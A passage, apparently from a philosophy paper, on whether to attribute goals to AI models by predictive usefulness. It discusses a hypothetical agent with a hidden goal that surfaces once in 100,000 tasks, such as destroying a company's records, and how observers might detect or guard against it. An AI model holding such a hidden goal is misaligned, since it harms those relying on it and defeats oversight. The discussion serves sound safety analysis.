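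Another objection is that the best explanation without a goal depends on the observer's tools. Anyone with a copy of a language model can run it in a new situation to see what it does. Attributing a goal won't predict its behavior better than that, so the rule seems to forbid attributing goals to any model that one can copy. The practitioner can answer that she still needs a goal to predict behavior in situations she can't test, either because there are too many or because she can't set them up. But then the attribution depends on her resources, and a representationalist will object that a system doesn't lose its desires when an observer gets a faster computer. Rajcic and Søgaard, who think a score for goal-directedness never describes the system alone, would expect this dependence.

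The most serious objection is that some dangerous goals rarely affect behavior. Suppose an agent with a hidden goal would act on it in only one task in 100,000. In 10,000 ordinary tasks, it would have about a 90% chance of never doing so. If the practitioner had given the hidden goal a probability of 1%, 10,000 harmless tasks would lower that only to about 0.9%. Attributing the goal would hardly have improved her predictions, so under the rule she would drop it, although the danger is almost as great as before. The two medical AIs are a more extreme case, because no amount of ordinary data could have distinguished them.

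The practitioner can limit the harm from the rule by using it to decide what to claim, and using a different standard to decide what to guard against. A 0.9% chance that an agent will destroy a company's records may be a good reason to keep the records out of its reach, even if she has no grounds to say it wants to destroy them. There are still endless possible goals that ordinary data can't rule out, and she can't take precautions against all of them. To decide which ones to guard against, she needs other evidence, such as what the training rewarded, what she finds inside the model, and how it behaves in situations where a hidden goal would be worth acting on.
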